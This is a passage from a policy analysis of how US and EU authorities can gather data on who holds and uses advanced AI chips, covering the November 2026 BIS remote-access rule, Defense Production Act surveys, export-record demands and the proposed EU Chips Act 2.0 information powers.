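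Smuggled H200s have also become harder to count since January 2026, when BIS opened a legal route to China for the chip. Finding an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer evidence of smuggling by itself, and a researcher would need the licence and shipping records to tell whether it arrived legally.

### The prosecutions of November 2025 and March 2026

Criminal cases can establish what happened in a particular smuggling scheme, but only if investigators find it. In November 2025 the US Justice Department indicted Chinese nationals accused of smuggling advanced chips to China through third countries, including Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. Asianet Newsable reported both cases, based on a release from the House Select Committee on China.

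The March case would be large compared with the smuggling estimates. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, that would buy 40,000 chips at $50,000 each, four times the low end of the 2024 range. The comparison is rough, since the alleged shipments may have taken place in other years and newer chips can cost more. It also depends on prosecutors proving the allegations.

Asianet Newsable's report gives no value for the November shipments and doesn't explain how investigators discovered either scheme. How they did so matters to the case for new data powers. If the first lead came from an export declaration or a customs entry, existing records can catch at least some smugglers. If it came from an informant, officials may have missed evidence in those records, or the records may have contained nothing useful.

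### What the November 2026 rule adds

The BIS rule of November 2026 creates records in several places where the US government had none. Sellers now generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement also applies to transfers within those countries. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips in these countries without a licence if BIS gets monthly reports on the transactions. A resale between two firms in Malaysia, which might previously have generated no official record, should now lead to a licence application or a report.

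The rule also requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre in any country if the supplier knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or the other listed countries. That is about 750 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score roughly 36,000 TPP each. The count includes capacity across data centres networked to share work. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that it can also include computing rented by a non-Chinese company that trains or supplies models for a user in China.

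A data centre that acquires large Chinese customers after the chips arrive must also obtain a licence. A data centre that already served such customers has 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, but anyone using the exemption must file details with BIS.

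| New record | Main contents | Does BIS receive it automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application for the five countries | Buyer, product, quantity and intended use | Yes |
| Monthly report on chips for US-owned companies there | Parties and their ultimate parents, destination, other end users, product, TPP, quantity and date | Yes |
| Licence application for a data centre above 12 million TPP | The site and the computing it provides to covered customers | Yes |
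| Filing for a recommender system | Details supporting the exemption | Yes |
| Evidence of a data centre's customer checks | Who owns or controls its customers | No, the supplier keeps it |

The monthly reports are the closest thing in the rule to a record of deliveries. They are due on the first business day of the following month, and BIS could combine them with its licence files to calculate how many advanced chips had legally reached each of the five countries and who had received them. Until now, it would have had to work this out from foreign customs data and company records. But the reports would not cover chips that arrived before the rule, including any that Chinese subsidiaries bought during the disputed year.

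The National Law Review's list of what the reports must contain includes product names and stock-keeping units (the seller's code for a product) but not serial numbers. All H100s of the same version can share a stock code, so an inspector who found one in China could not tell from the reports alone which buyer it had come from, but could narrow the search to firms that had received that product.

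For remote use, the rule depends heavily on what suppliers can learn about other companies' customers. A supplier must keep records of its customer checks, and these must cover whether people or companies from the listed countries own or control any of the data centre's customers. Holland & Knight read the rule as presuming that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information. This presumption gives the data centre a reason to cooperate, but it does little if a customer lies to the data centre about its ownership and the checks don't catch the lie.

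The 12 million TPP threshold leaves smaller rentals outside the licence system. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unlinked data centres, 7,000 in total, without any site exceeding the threshold, so long as the sites had no other Chinese customers. Splitting up the chips would make them much less useful for training one large model, which needs fast connections between processors. It would matter far less for running finished models, because each request needs only a few chips.

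Smugglers can also move to countries where sales still need no licence. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five, but officials would first have to notice the shift, probably from the same broad customs data they had before. Beyond those five, sales to China and other countries on older US control lists also need a licence, as do sales to the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for approved companies. For many of these destinations, including the Emirates, A&O Shearman reports a presumption that BIS will approve the application. Even when approval is almost certain, the application gives BIS a record of the buyer.

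BIS may learn about some earlier transactions if companies accept its new reading of the 2023 rule. The agency now says the rule always covered chips supplied to a foreign data centre if a Chinese company bought them directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the site's computing capacity. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to disclose the violation themselves.

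Many companies had understood the law differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, since the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's new claims about past deployments contestable. A data-centre company that reported its old contracts would give BIS information it has never had, but would also admit to violations that its lawyers may think never occurred.

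## Powers to demand chip data in the United States

When nobody has applied for a licence or filed a report, BIS has to get its information from the companies that made, sold or hold the chips. Two laws let it demand that information. BIS uses the Defense Production Act of 1950 to survey whole industries, which can include companies it has no reason to suspect, but the penalty for refusing to answer is small. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 carries severe penalties and lets BIS demand records of controlled goods from the firms that trade in them, but BIS has to know which firm to ask.

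### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 gives the President power to collect information from industry, and presidents have delegated it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Industrial Base Surveys* contains the regulation that governs its use, 15 CFR Part 702. BIS may require reports, tell firms what records to keep, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. In practice it mostly sends questionnaires. *BIS Deploys Assessment On The Use Of Mature-node Chip* (2024) reports that the agency has conducted over 150 surveys since 1986, on subjects from shipbuilding to rocket propulsion.

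BIS can survey almost anyone, including companies, universities, trade unions and government bodies, but only to assess how well US industry can support national defence or to carry out another duty under the Act. It may not ask for data it can already get in adequate form from another authoritative source. A survey of AI chip supply would probably meet both conditions, since the US military uses AI and no agency has the figures. A survey meant to catch smugglers would be harder to defend, because catching smugglers falls under export-control law. BIS does use surveys to gather data on export controls, but for the stated purpose of informing policy.

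A firm has to answer the question BIS asked, so sending only a total does not comply if BIS wants customers listed by name. This legal duty overrides private agreements, including the confidentiality agreements that foundries and chip designers normally sign. The guidance attached to the regulation gives the example of a list of all customers who order one particular product, so BIS could presumably ask Nvidia who bought H100s and how many each customer took.

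If a firm doesn't answer, BIS can issue a subpoena, and if the firm ignores that too, the government can ask a federal district court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine is less than half the price of one H100, even at $25,000. A large company therefore has more to fear from the court order, because a judge can punish defiance much more heavily. Knowingly giving a false answer is a separate federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

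BIS treats all answers as confidential. It may disclose them only if the Under Secretary who runs the agency decides that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully leaks an answer faces the same maximum penalty as a firm that refuses to give one. These protections should make firms more willing to cooperate, but they prevent outside researchers from checking the data.

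BIS's survey power is weakest abroad. BIS may exempt firms with no physical presence in the United States, and US courts can do little to such firms anyway. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix have US sites, so they could not claim this exemption, but it is less clear whether a court could make them hand over files kept in Taiwan or South Korea. The Malaysian shell company that bought 2,400 AI chips could probably have ignored a survey. It might also have qualified for a second exemption, which BIS may give to firms in business for less than a year.

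### Whether Section 705 is still in force

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is in force under an extension that runs to 11 December 2026. Congress renews most of the Act for limited periods. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that never expire, and Section 705 isn't one of them.

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November with a new expiry date of 30 January 2026. In December 2025, the annual defence authorization act extended the deadline to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). During the lapse of about six weeks, BIS probably had no power to send a new compulsory survey. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records one other lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991.

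Congress extended the defence production authorities again in a stopgap funding law that President Trump signed in early September. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) confirms that the signed version included the extension. The new expiry date, 11 December, comes from a clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of that law.

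A longer extension has support in the House of Representatives. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would renew the Act until September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching one. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another short extension of expiring programmes as one of the likelier outcomes in December.

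Short extensions matter less for a single questionnaire than for permanent reporting. BIS still plans new surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that the Pentagon and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on industrial 3D printing. But a company required to build a system for quarterly chip reports could reasonably ask whether the duty would still exist by the second quarter.

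### The voluntary request of 2021

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage that had idled US car factories, the Commerce Department asked companies throughout the supply chain to fill in a questionnaire within 45 days. The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told industry representatives that she might use the Defense Production Act or other tools if they didn't respond, according to *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* (Leonard, 2021). Many companies had refused to share business data in earlier meetings.

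Distrust between companies was part of the trouble. Raimondo told Leonard that chipmakers suspected some customers of ordering two or three times what they needed and stockpiling the rest, so the chipmakers could not tell how much demand was real. Customers complained that suppliers had cut their deliveries without explanation. A government could in theory compare both sides' figures without showing either side the other's.

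To do so, it needed to know who was buying which chips, so the questionnaire asked chipmakers to name the three largest customers for each product and estimate each one's share of sales. This was the information foreign companies least wanted to give. TSMC said it would not reveal sensitive customer information. It answered before the 8 November deadline but left out customer-specific data, and Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly did much the same. South Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, also objected, telling the US trade representative in October that the request was very broad and covered trade secrets.

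Commerce nevertheless received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker, and published a summary in January 2022. Between 2019 and 2021, chip buyers' median stock fell from 40 days' supply to less than five, while median demand rose 17 per cent. The main bottleneck was factory capacity, particularly for older kinds of chip. These findings gave officials a much better idea of which shortages to worry about.

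The answers were less useful for finding hoarders. A median of five days suggests that most of the buyers who answered were not hoarding, but a company with a large stockpile had a strong reason not to answer, and a few such companies would barely have changed the median even if they had. Without the customer data, officials could not check buyers' answers against the chipmakers' deliveries. Raimondo's threat probably encouraged companies to cooperate, though she did not carry it out. TSMC and Samsung also hoped for US subsidies for new factories, so they had another reason to cooperate as far as they could without exposing their customers.

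### The compulsory chip surveys

BIS has since sent two compulsory surveys about chips. Congress ordered one in the defence authorization act for 2021, to assess whether the US microelectronics industry could support national defence. *BIS Microelectronics Assessments* describes this survey as covering manufacture, design and end use. It led to a report in December 2023, after which BIS continued the work with a focus on materials and equipment.

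BIS estimated that its questionnaire, the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, would take an average of 14 hours to complete. Companies had to give the location, energy use and weekly capacity in wafers of each of their facilities, including foreign ones. They also had to name up to ten of their most important outside providers for each of four functions: design, manufacturing, packaging and distribution. In addition, they had to report how many weeks' supply of materials they kept in stock. Such answers can show where an industry depends on a single factory or country.

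Answers to the form would be little help in counting AI chips. The form sorted products into broad categories such as logic and memory, and asked what share of the revenue from each category came from uses such as cars, phones and servers. A company that designed only AI chips could truthfully answer that all its revenue came from logic chips and 95 per cent of it from servers, without telling BIS how many chips it had sold. The form also asked companies to rate their confidence in their end-use estimates from 1 to 5, so BIS evidently expected some of the estimates to be guesses.

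The December 2023 report prompted Raimondo to request a survey of mature-node chips, which are made with older processes and used in products such as cars and medical devices. BIS began the survey in January 2024, under Section 705, to find out how much critical US industries relied on chips from Chinese companies. BIS said the survey was a one-time collection, separate from its rules on advanced chips.

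BIS announced the results eleven months later, in *BIS Publishes Assessment on the Use of Mature-Node Chips* (2024). About half of the companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from foundries based in China. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, called companies "shockingly unaware" of where their chips came from. From the information companies provided, BIS concluded that more than two thirds of their products contained chips made in China, though these were a limited share of the chips in those products.

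The finding about companies' ignorance of their suppliers is firmer than the two-thirds figure. Companies had to answer, and one that knew its suppliers would have little to gain from claiming it didn't. The two-thirds figure depends on how BIS treated products of unknown origin, which it did not explain in the announcement. BIS also did not say how many companies it surveyed, in either this announcement or the one for the earlier survey, so readers can't judge from them how well the respondents represent their industries.

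Compulsion could not produce records that the companies had never kept. The same problem would arise with AI chips, though at a different point. A carmaker buys cheap chips inside components from many suppliers and may never learn who made them. A server maker knows that it has installed eight processors worth tens of thousands of dollars each, but it or a reseller may not know where the machine went after the next sale. Section 705 also lets BIS order companies to keep records, so BIS could in principle require US firms to record this information for future sales. The two chip surveys, however, asked only for what companies already knew or could estimate.

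### The proposal for quarterly reports on computing clusters

In September 2024 BIS proposed using Section 705 to require quarterly reports from companies that trained the largest AI models or owned the largest computing clusters. President Biden had ordered BIS to collect this information in Executive Order 14110. BIS had sent a one-off survey in January 2024 to companies it believed were developing powerful general-purpose models, and the proposal would have made reporting a permanent requirement.

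According to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, companies would have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. They would also have had to report any cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second and whose machines were linked by data-centre networking of more than 300 gigabits per second. Companies planning either would have had to report as well. The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included both individuals and companies.

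The cluster threshold was very high, equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed of about 10^15 operations per second, or 50,000 at their 8-bit speed. Even the lower figure is about 67 times the threshold of 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule on remote access. xAI's Colossus site would have qualified in June 2025 by either measure, but the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would have been far too few.

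The training threshold could cover smaller sites. At 40 per cent of its theoretical 16-bit speed, a realistic rate for a large training run, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. A company would need to run about 29,000 H100s for 100 days to reach 10^26 operations. If it rented them, BIS would have learned about the user as well as the hardware.

Much of the questionnaire concerned the models rather than the chips. BIS wanted to know what physical and digital security developers used to protect their training and finished models from theft. It also wanted the results of safety tests in which people try to make a model help with weapons or cyberattacks.

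BIS justified these reporting requirements under the Defense Production Act by arguing that AI models were becoming integral to industries essential to national defence. If the reports revealed gaps, the government could decide whether to invest in the missing capabilities or in better safeguards. The argument is plausible for a country whose armed forces buy AI systems, but it is broad enough to cover almost any important technology. This was also an unusual use of Section 705. In an ordinary survey, BIS chooses the recipients and asks once, whereas here anyone who crossed a threshold would have had to report without being asked and keep reporting for as long as they stayed above it.

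President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule, and the proposal seems to have gone no further. The revocation ended BIS's instruction to collect the reports but did not change Section 705, so a later president could order the same reports again as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

### Demands for export records

Export-control law gives BIS a more forceful way to question a particular company. BIS can demand the records that exporters have to keep for five years, including those of foreign companies that re-export or transfer goods subject to US export controls. It can also issue subpoenas. Neither power requires an industry study, and Congress made the law permanent.

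The penalties are much larger than those for not answering a survey. BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to roughly $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the $120 million order of servers with 2,400 H100s, the maximum would be $240 million. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Making a false statement to BIS during an investigation is a separate violation.

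To trace a missing server, BIS might start with the serial number of a machine seen in China. It could use the server maker's records to identify the distributor that bought the machine, and the distributor's invoice to identify the next buyer. BIS could then ask that buyer for proof of delivery and the freight company for its shipping documents, using each answer to find the next company to approach. The search stops when it reaches a company that has closed, has forged its papers or has no reason to fear a US penalty, so a smuggler will try to put such a company early in the chain.

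Without a lead, BIS can't ask every reseller in the world for every invoice, and it has too few officers to read them all. It also can't use export records to count chips that never leave the United States, because a sale between US companies for domestic use is normally not an export. If BIS is worried about a company's future sales, it can write to the company and require a licence for them, as Nvidia said the Commerce Department had done for its sales to Chinese-owned buyers. BIS should then receive an application for each later sale.

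### Disclosure as a condition of a licence

BIS can use licence applications to collect information before companies export chips. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips shows how much it can ask for when a company is eager to make a sale. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that applicants have to supply a lot of information that BIS had not always requested.

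Besides TPP and memory bandwidth, they must give the chip's memory capacity, the speed of its connections to other chips and its peak power use, and explain any changes to the specifications.

The cap on exports to China and Macau, which the rule measures in total TPP, also requires Nvidia to give BIS sales figures that it does not publish. If Nvidia had shipped 200,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could send fewer than 100,000 to China, and it would have to show BIS the US figure to prove it was within the limit.

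Applicants must obtain and submit the customer's procedures for preventing unauthorized people from accessing the chips. They must also list remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, giving their legal names, addresses, owners and any intermediaries, and describe the physical security of the site that receives the chips. If the customer sells AI services, further commitments apply, including one against undisclosed transfers of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

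Since 15 January 2026 the United States has charged a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain AI chips that are not for the US market. It defines those chips by TPP and memory bandwidth, so importers have to distinguish an H200 from an ordinary processor, which the international customs codes don't require. Any H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China should therefore leave a customs entry as well as a licence file.

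Most of this information comes from the applicant or its customer, and much of it describes plans. A Chinese data centre can list its remote users truthfully and add others months later. The exporter can pass on the customer's access rules but can't easily check whether the customer's staff follow them. BIS was due to receive at least $10 million in its 2026 budget to enforce its restrictions on advanced chips, which should pay for some checks. The budget had not yet become law when Mayer Brown reported this.

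BIS may also receive few applications. As of January 2026, Chinese customs had reportedly paused clearance of H200s, and officials had told Chinese companies not to buy them unless necessary. If Chinese companies don't buy the chips, BIS will learn little from the rule, however detailed its questions are.

### Which of the five questions these powers can answer

| Question | Section 705 survey | Demand for export records | H200 licence conditions |
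|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist? | Yes for most chips made outside China, as of one date | No | Only US shipments and planned exports of the chip in question |
| Who bought them? | Yes for first buyers, and for later buyers if US sellers know them | Yes for the sales BIS asks about | Yes for the proposed sale |
| Where are they? | Only where holders within reach of US law answer | Last recorded delivery address | Intended site |
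| Who owns them now? | Only where owners within reach of US law answer | Only if every seller in the chain kept records and answers | The buyer named in the application |
| Who uses them? | What US cloud providers know about their customers | Rarely | Expected remote users in eight places |

BIS could use a survey to find out how many advanced AI chips exist, at least outside China, without a new law. The largest of the dozen or so firms that make them have US sites. If each response took 14 hours, as in the microelectronics survey, a dozen would take 168 hours. Chip designers would also have to respond, to supply the performance figures. The survey would cover chips that Google designs for its own data centres, which never appear on a sales invoice. BIS does not appear to have sent such a survey, and would have to repeat it regularly to keep the total current.

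The same survey could identify the first buyers if BIS insisted on the customer names that TSMC withheld in 2021. Many of those buyers are server makers and distributors, so BIS would then have to question them too. It would get reliable answers from companies that could lose business in the United States, but fewer from small resellers abroad.

Within the United States, BIS could ask data-centre operators where chips are and who owns them, and ask cloud providers who rents them. Outside the United States, BIS can learn where a server was delivered and who was supposed to use it, but it cannot use these powers to establish a chip's current location or owner if the people who have the chip refuse to answer. Companies may not know where the chip is or who owns it, and smugglers will not disclose it.

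## The European Union's move from voluntary to compulsory requests

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can't normally make chip companies answer its questions as BIS can under Section 705. Under the EU's Chips Act of 2023, companies can refuse unless EU governments have declared a semiconductor crisis. The Commission's proposed replacement, *Chips Act 2.0* (June 2026), would let it demand answers earlier, as soon as a serious shortage threatened. Both measures serve security of supply. The Commission wants to know whether European factories, hospitals and armed forces will get the chips they need, and it designed neither measure to find out who owns or uses advanced AI chips.

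### How the 2023 Act works

In ordinary times, the Commission maps the chip industry mainly from data that anyone can read or buy, and watches for signs of trouble. If it needs more, it can send questions to companies, which don't have to reply. Member states also monitor "key market actors", the companies whose failure would do the most harm, but these companies don't have to answer either.

The Commission can compel answers only during a "crisis stage". *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, explains the two-part test, which the new proposal keeps almost word for word. Serious disruption must be causing significant shortages, and those shortages must prevent essential products from being supplied, repaired or maintained, to an extent that seriously harms critical sectors. There are 13 critical sectors, including energy, health, digital infrastructure and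 defence. If the Commission has "concrete and reliable evidence" that both conditions hold, it can propose a crisis stage to the Council, where national governments decide by qualified majority (normally 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population).

Freshfields considers the evidence requirement a meaningful safeguard because suspicion alone won't satisfy it. But the requirement also makes the rules somewhat circular, since the best evidence of a shortage is in companies' stock and order records, which the Commission can't demand until it has shown that one exists.

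### The Nexperia disruption of autumn 2025

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that cost very little but go into almost every car. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block management decisions at Nexperia, fearing that the company would move technology and production out of Europe. A few days later China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged roughly 70 per cent of its chips. European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production within weeks, and Honda halted a plant in Mexico. China began allowing shipments again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month.

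To judge how serious this was, officials needed to know how many weeks of stock carmakers, parts suppliers and distributors had, and which Nexperia chips they could replace with another company's. The EU did not declare a crisis, so companies could keep this information to themselves. It isn't clear that the EU could have declared one. The critical sectors include "transport", but that covers services such as railways, airports and traffic control, not car manufacturing, so idle car factories alone would probably not have met the test.

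The European Commission mentions Nexperia only once in its explanation of the proposal, as an example of a sudden shock, and doesn't say which questions companies refused to answer. Its broader case comes from an evaluation that covered the 2023 Act up to the end of November 2025, including most of the disruption. The evaluation found that the EU's insight into chip supply chains was "too limited to support strong crisis preparedness", partly because data collection was fragmented and the data sensitive. The Commission also refers to difficulties in getting information during several past disruptions. This is plausible, especially since TSMC and others withheld customer data when the US government made a voluntary request for information in 2021. But the Commission doesn't say how many companies it asked or how many refused, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem came from companies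 refusing and how much from nobody having the data.

### Monitoring and the Platform (Articles 33 to 36)

The proposal leaves ordinary monitoring voluntary. The main change is that the Commission could compel answers between the first warning and a declared crisis.

| Stage | Articles in the proposal | Who may receive questions | Must they answer under the 2023 Act? | Must they answer under the proposal? |
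|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitoring | 33, 35 | Companies in the EU's chip industry | No | No |
| Risk of serious disruption | 37, 38 | Companies selling in the EU that are outside the Platform, and the Platform itself | No | Yes |
| Declared crisis | 39, 41 | All companies in the chip supply chain | Yes | Yes |

Under Article 33, the Commission would map which products and infrastructure depend on chips, what user industries need, and where the EU relies on foreign technology. It would use this mapping to draw up a list of early warning indicators, such as unusual delivery times, price surges, export restrictions or the closure of an important supplier. The Commission would monitor these indicators under Article 35, and member states would watch the key market actors they had identified under Article 36. National authorities would also keep a contact list of chip companies in their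 territory, which would save time in an emergency.

Article 34 would create a Business-to-Business Semiconductor Supply Chain Platform, a "digital twin" of the supply chain. This shared computer model, built from company data, could test how the loss of a factory or a material would affect the rest of the chain. Each participant would see its own data and anonymous totals. The Platform's representative would have to tell the Commission about any disruption they learned of or expected.

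Most companies could choose whether to join, but Freshfields identifies two groups that would have to. The first is "European semiconductor technology initiatives", a status for projects that bring something new to the EU, though the duty covers only their production facilities. The second is strategic projects, which are large cross-border ventures.

Only "domestic" companies could take part, but these include companies owned and controlled from any place that has signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, as the United States, South Korea and Taiwan have. Nvidia, Samsung and TSMC would therefore seem to qualify. Nexperia probably would not, because China hasn't signed and the Commission would look at who ultimately controls a company.

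The Platform's usefulness would depend on what companies put into it. The European Commission describes it in one place as a way to share "non-commercially sensitive information in an aggregated form". Under competition law, participants could not show one another their prices, sales volumes, production levels or capacities. The Platform could still collect such figures in confidence, and a realistic stress test would need many of them. If companies supplied only what they were willing to publish, the model would add little to what the Commission can already buy from market analysts.

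### Requests before a crisis (Articles 37 and 38)

Under Article 37, a national authority that learned of a risk of serious disruption would have to alert the Commission. The Commission would then call an extraordinary meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, and could consult other affected countries. After that meeting, Article 38 would let the Commission send compulsory requests for information. It would have to consult the Board but would not need its approval, and the Council would not vote.

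Article 38 covers more stages of the chip industry than the crisis powers do. It applies to companies in the chip "value chain", which the proposal defines as running from a chip's conception to its end use, including building chips into finished products. The crisis powers apply to the "supply chain", which ends with packaging. If the Nexperia dispute were repeated, the Commission could probably use Article 38 to ask carmakers about their stocks of chips within days, although the crisis powers would not cover carmakers. Article 38 also applies to any company in the value chain that sells goods or services in the EU, even if it has no office there.

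Each request would have to state its purpose, legal basis and deadline, and ask for no more than necessary. Companies that joined the Platform would not receive individual requests at this stage. The Commission would question the Platform instead, and the impact assessment describes this measure as a request for aggregate data. Aggregate data could hide the companies in trouble. If carmakers had an average of five weeks' stock, each might have five weeks, or half might have ten and the rest none. The exemption would give companies a reason to join, but it would also let those with the most useful records avoid direct questions until governments had declared a crisis.

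Parts of the Commission's explanation conflict with Article 38, which is the text that would become law. In a passage on fundamental rights, the Commission assures companies that it can send requests only after the crisis stage is activated, but Article 38 allows them earlier. Elsewhere, the Commission writes that assessments before a formal crisis would be only "on a qualitative basis", a limit that Article 38 does not contain. If the Commission kept to that limit anyway, it might ask a distributor whether supplies were running low but not how many chips remained.

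### Duties in a declared crisis (Articles 39 to 41)

Article 39 keeps the existing test and the Council vote. A crisis stage could last up to 12 months, and the Council could extend it. During that time, Article 41 would let the Commission question all companies in the supply chain about what they can produce, in what quantity, and what is holding up production. The article's examples include current stocks, average delivery times and the expected output of each EU factory over the next three months. Questions about stocks could cover foreign factories that a company runs, hires or buys from. The Commission would send a copy of the request to the member state where the production site is.

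During the crisis stage, the Commission could also take stronger measures. It could require some manufacturers to put crisis-related orders first (Article 42), and it could buy chips on behalf of several governments (Article 43).

During a crisis, Article 41 would require an EU company that received a foreign government's request about its chip business to share both the request and the information it provided with the Commission. If BIS sent a Section 705 survey to a Dutch or German chipmaker during a European crisis, the Commission would see the answers too. It is unclear whether the duty would also apply outside a crisis. Article 51 includes a fine for breaching the same duty before a crisis, but Article 38 contains no such duty, so the fine appears to be left over from an earlier draft.

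### Fines, secrecy and small firms (Articles 50 to 54)

The proposal sets a maximum fine of €300,000 for companies that, intentionally or through gross negligence, give wrong, incomplete or misleading answers or miss the deadline. The maximum is €150,000 for failing to report a foreign government's request, and €50,000 for small and medium-sized companies in either case. The 2023 Act already allows fines of up to €300,000 for crisis requests, but under the proposal the Commission could also impose them before a crisis.

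A €300,000 fine is small for a large company. A firm with annual revenue of €10 billion takes in that much about every 16 minutes. If the same firm ignored an order to give certain customers priority, it could face a penalty of 1.5 per cent of its daily turnover, or about €410,000, for every working day. Refusing to provide any information could therefore cost the firm less than ignoring a priority order for one day. The fine is still far above the $10,000 maximum in the US law, but the EU proposal has no prison sentence and no daily penalty for withholding information.

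Before imposing a fine, the Commission would have to hear the company's case and give it at least 14 days to respond. The Commission would have two years from the offence to act, and the EU's Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 50 requires officials to keep company information secret and use it only for the purposes of the regulation. The Commission could share data from its monitoring and preventive requests with other countries' authorities, but only in totals that reveal nothing about any individual company, and only under a confidentiality agreement. It would have to notify the European Semiconductor Board first.

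Small firms would also have to answer requests, though their maximum fine would be lower. The Commission would have to avoid burdening them disproportionately, but there would be no fixed limit on the length or number of requests. Small firms would also risk a larger share of their revenue than large companies. A fine of €50,000 is 2.5 per cent of annual revenue for a firm with €2 million, while €300,000 is 0.003 per cent for one with €10 billion.

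### The impact assessment

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) lists five causes of Europe's chip problems. The fifth is that public authorities have too little information about the resilience of the European supply chain. The report covers it in about two pages, compared with fifteen on dependence on foreign suppliers.

The main evidence in the Commission's summary is the evaluation's finding that data collection was fragmented. The Commission also received 105 responses to its public consultation, 209 to a call for evidence and 64 to a targeted survey. Its summary of the responses lists worries about finance, slow permits, a lack of skilled workers and reliance on foreign suppliers, but doesn't mention information for public authorities. This isn't surprising, because companies feel a shortage of money or staff themselves, while a lack of data mainly troubles officials.

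The officials compared three options. The first was to keep the 2023 Act unchanged. The second was to improve general conditions for the industry, and it included both the Platform and compulsory requests before a crisis. The third, which the Commission chose, added strategic projects, support for public buyers of new chips and declarations about chip sourcing in public procurement. Since the second and third options contained the same two data measures, the comparison can't show whether compulsory requests are worth having. The officials needed another option with the Platform but only voluntary requests to test that. None of the three options included regular compulsory reporting.

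The European Commission estimates that a large firm would need up to ten working days to answer a request, at a cost of about €2,783. If every relevant company received one, the total would be up to €1.34 million, which implies about 480 companies. Ten eight-hour days is nearly six times the 14 hours that BIS allowed for its microelectronics questionnaire. The estimate also assumes a cost of about €278 a day, which seems low for the engineers and lawyers who would probably prepare the answers. Even so, the cost would be modest for an industry of this size.

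The Platform is much more expensive than direct requests, costing the EU about €70 million to set up and run. The Commission could send every company in the sector more than 50 requests before the combined cost of those requests reached that amount. The Platform would also provide stress tests and warnings that a questionnaire can't, and the Commission hopes that participants will eventually pay for it. But if the aim is only to learn who has stock during a shortage, a direct request looks like much better value.

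### Criticism and progress by December 2026

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first version on 28 January 2026. It wanted a fuller account of Europe's existing and required capacity, clearer objectives, and more detail on the measures and their costs. It accepted a revised version on 30 March, with reservations about a scheme to encourage "trusted" chips, the fit with other EU policies, and the risk of wasting money. According to the Commission, none of these reservations concerned the new information powers.

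European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) found that the assessment had no operational objectives, discussed proportionality only in scattered places and could have explained the limits of its data in more detail. The Commission has not set a target for the information powers, such as knowing stocks of a critical chip within two weeks of an alert, so a later evaluation would have little to judge them against. The Commission's main performance indicators concern foreign investment, skilled workers and funding for young companies.

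Parliament and the Council must both approve the law, on an equal footing according to the European Parliament's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026). The proposal went to Parliament's industry, research and energy committee. Neither institution appears to have adopted a position by December 2026, so the 2023 rules still apply. The 2023 Act took about 19 months from proposal to entry into force, and at that pace the new one would take effect around January 2028. Freshfields expects the wider range of companies covered to be among the most debated points, and industry groups have objected to the new demands.

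### AI chips in European data centres

The EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for AI chips, so the Commission might well use these powers if they ran short. AI-related chips could make up more than 70 per cent of the semiconductor market by 2030, according to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). Before a crisis, unless Nvidia had joined the Platform, the Commission could ask it how long European customers were waiting and how much stock it had for them. The Commission could ask server makers similar questions.

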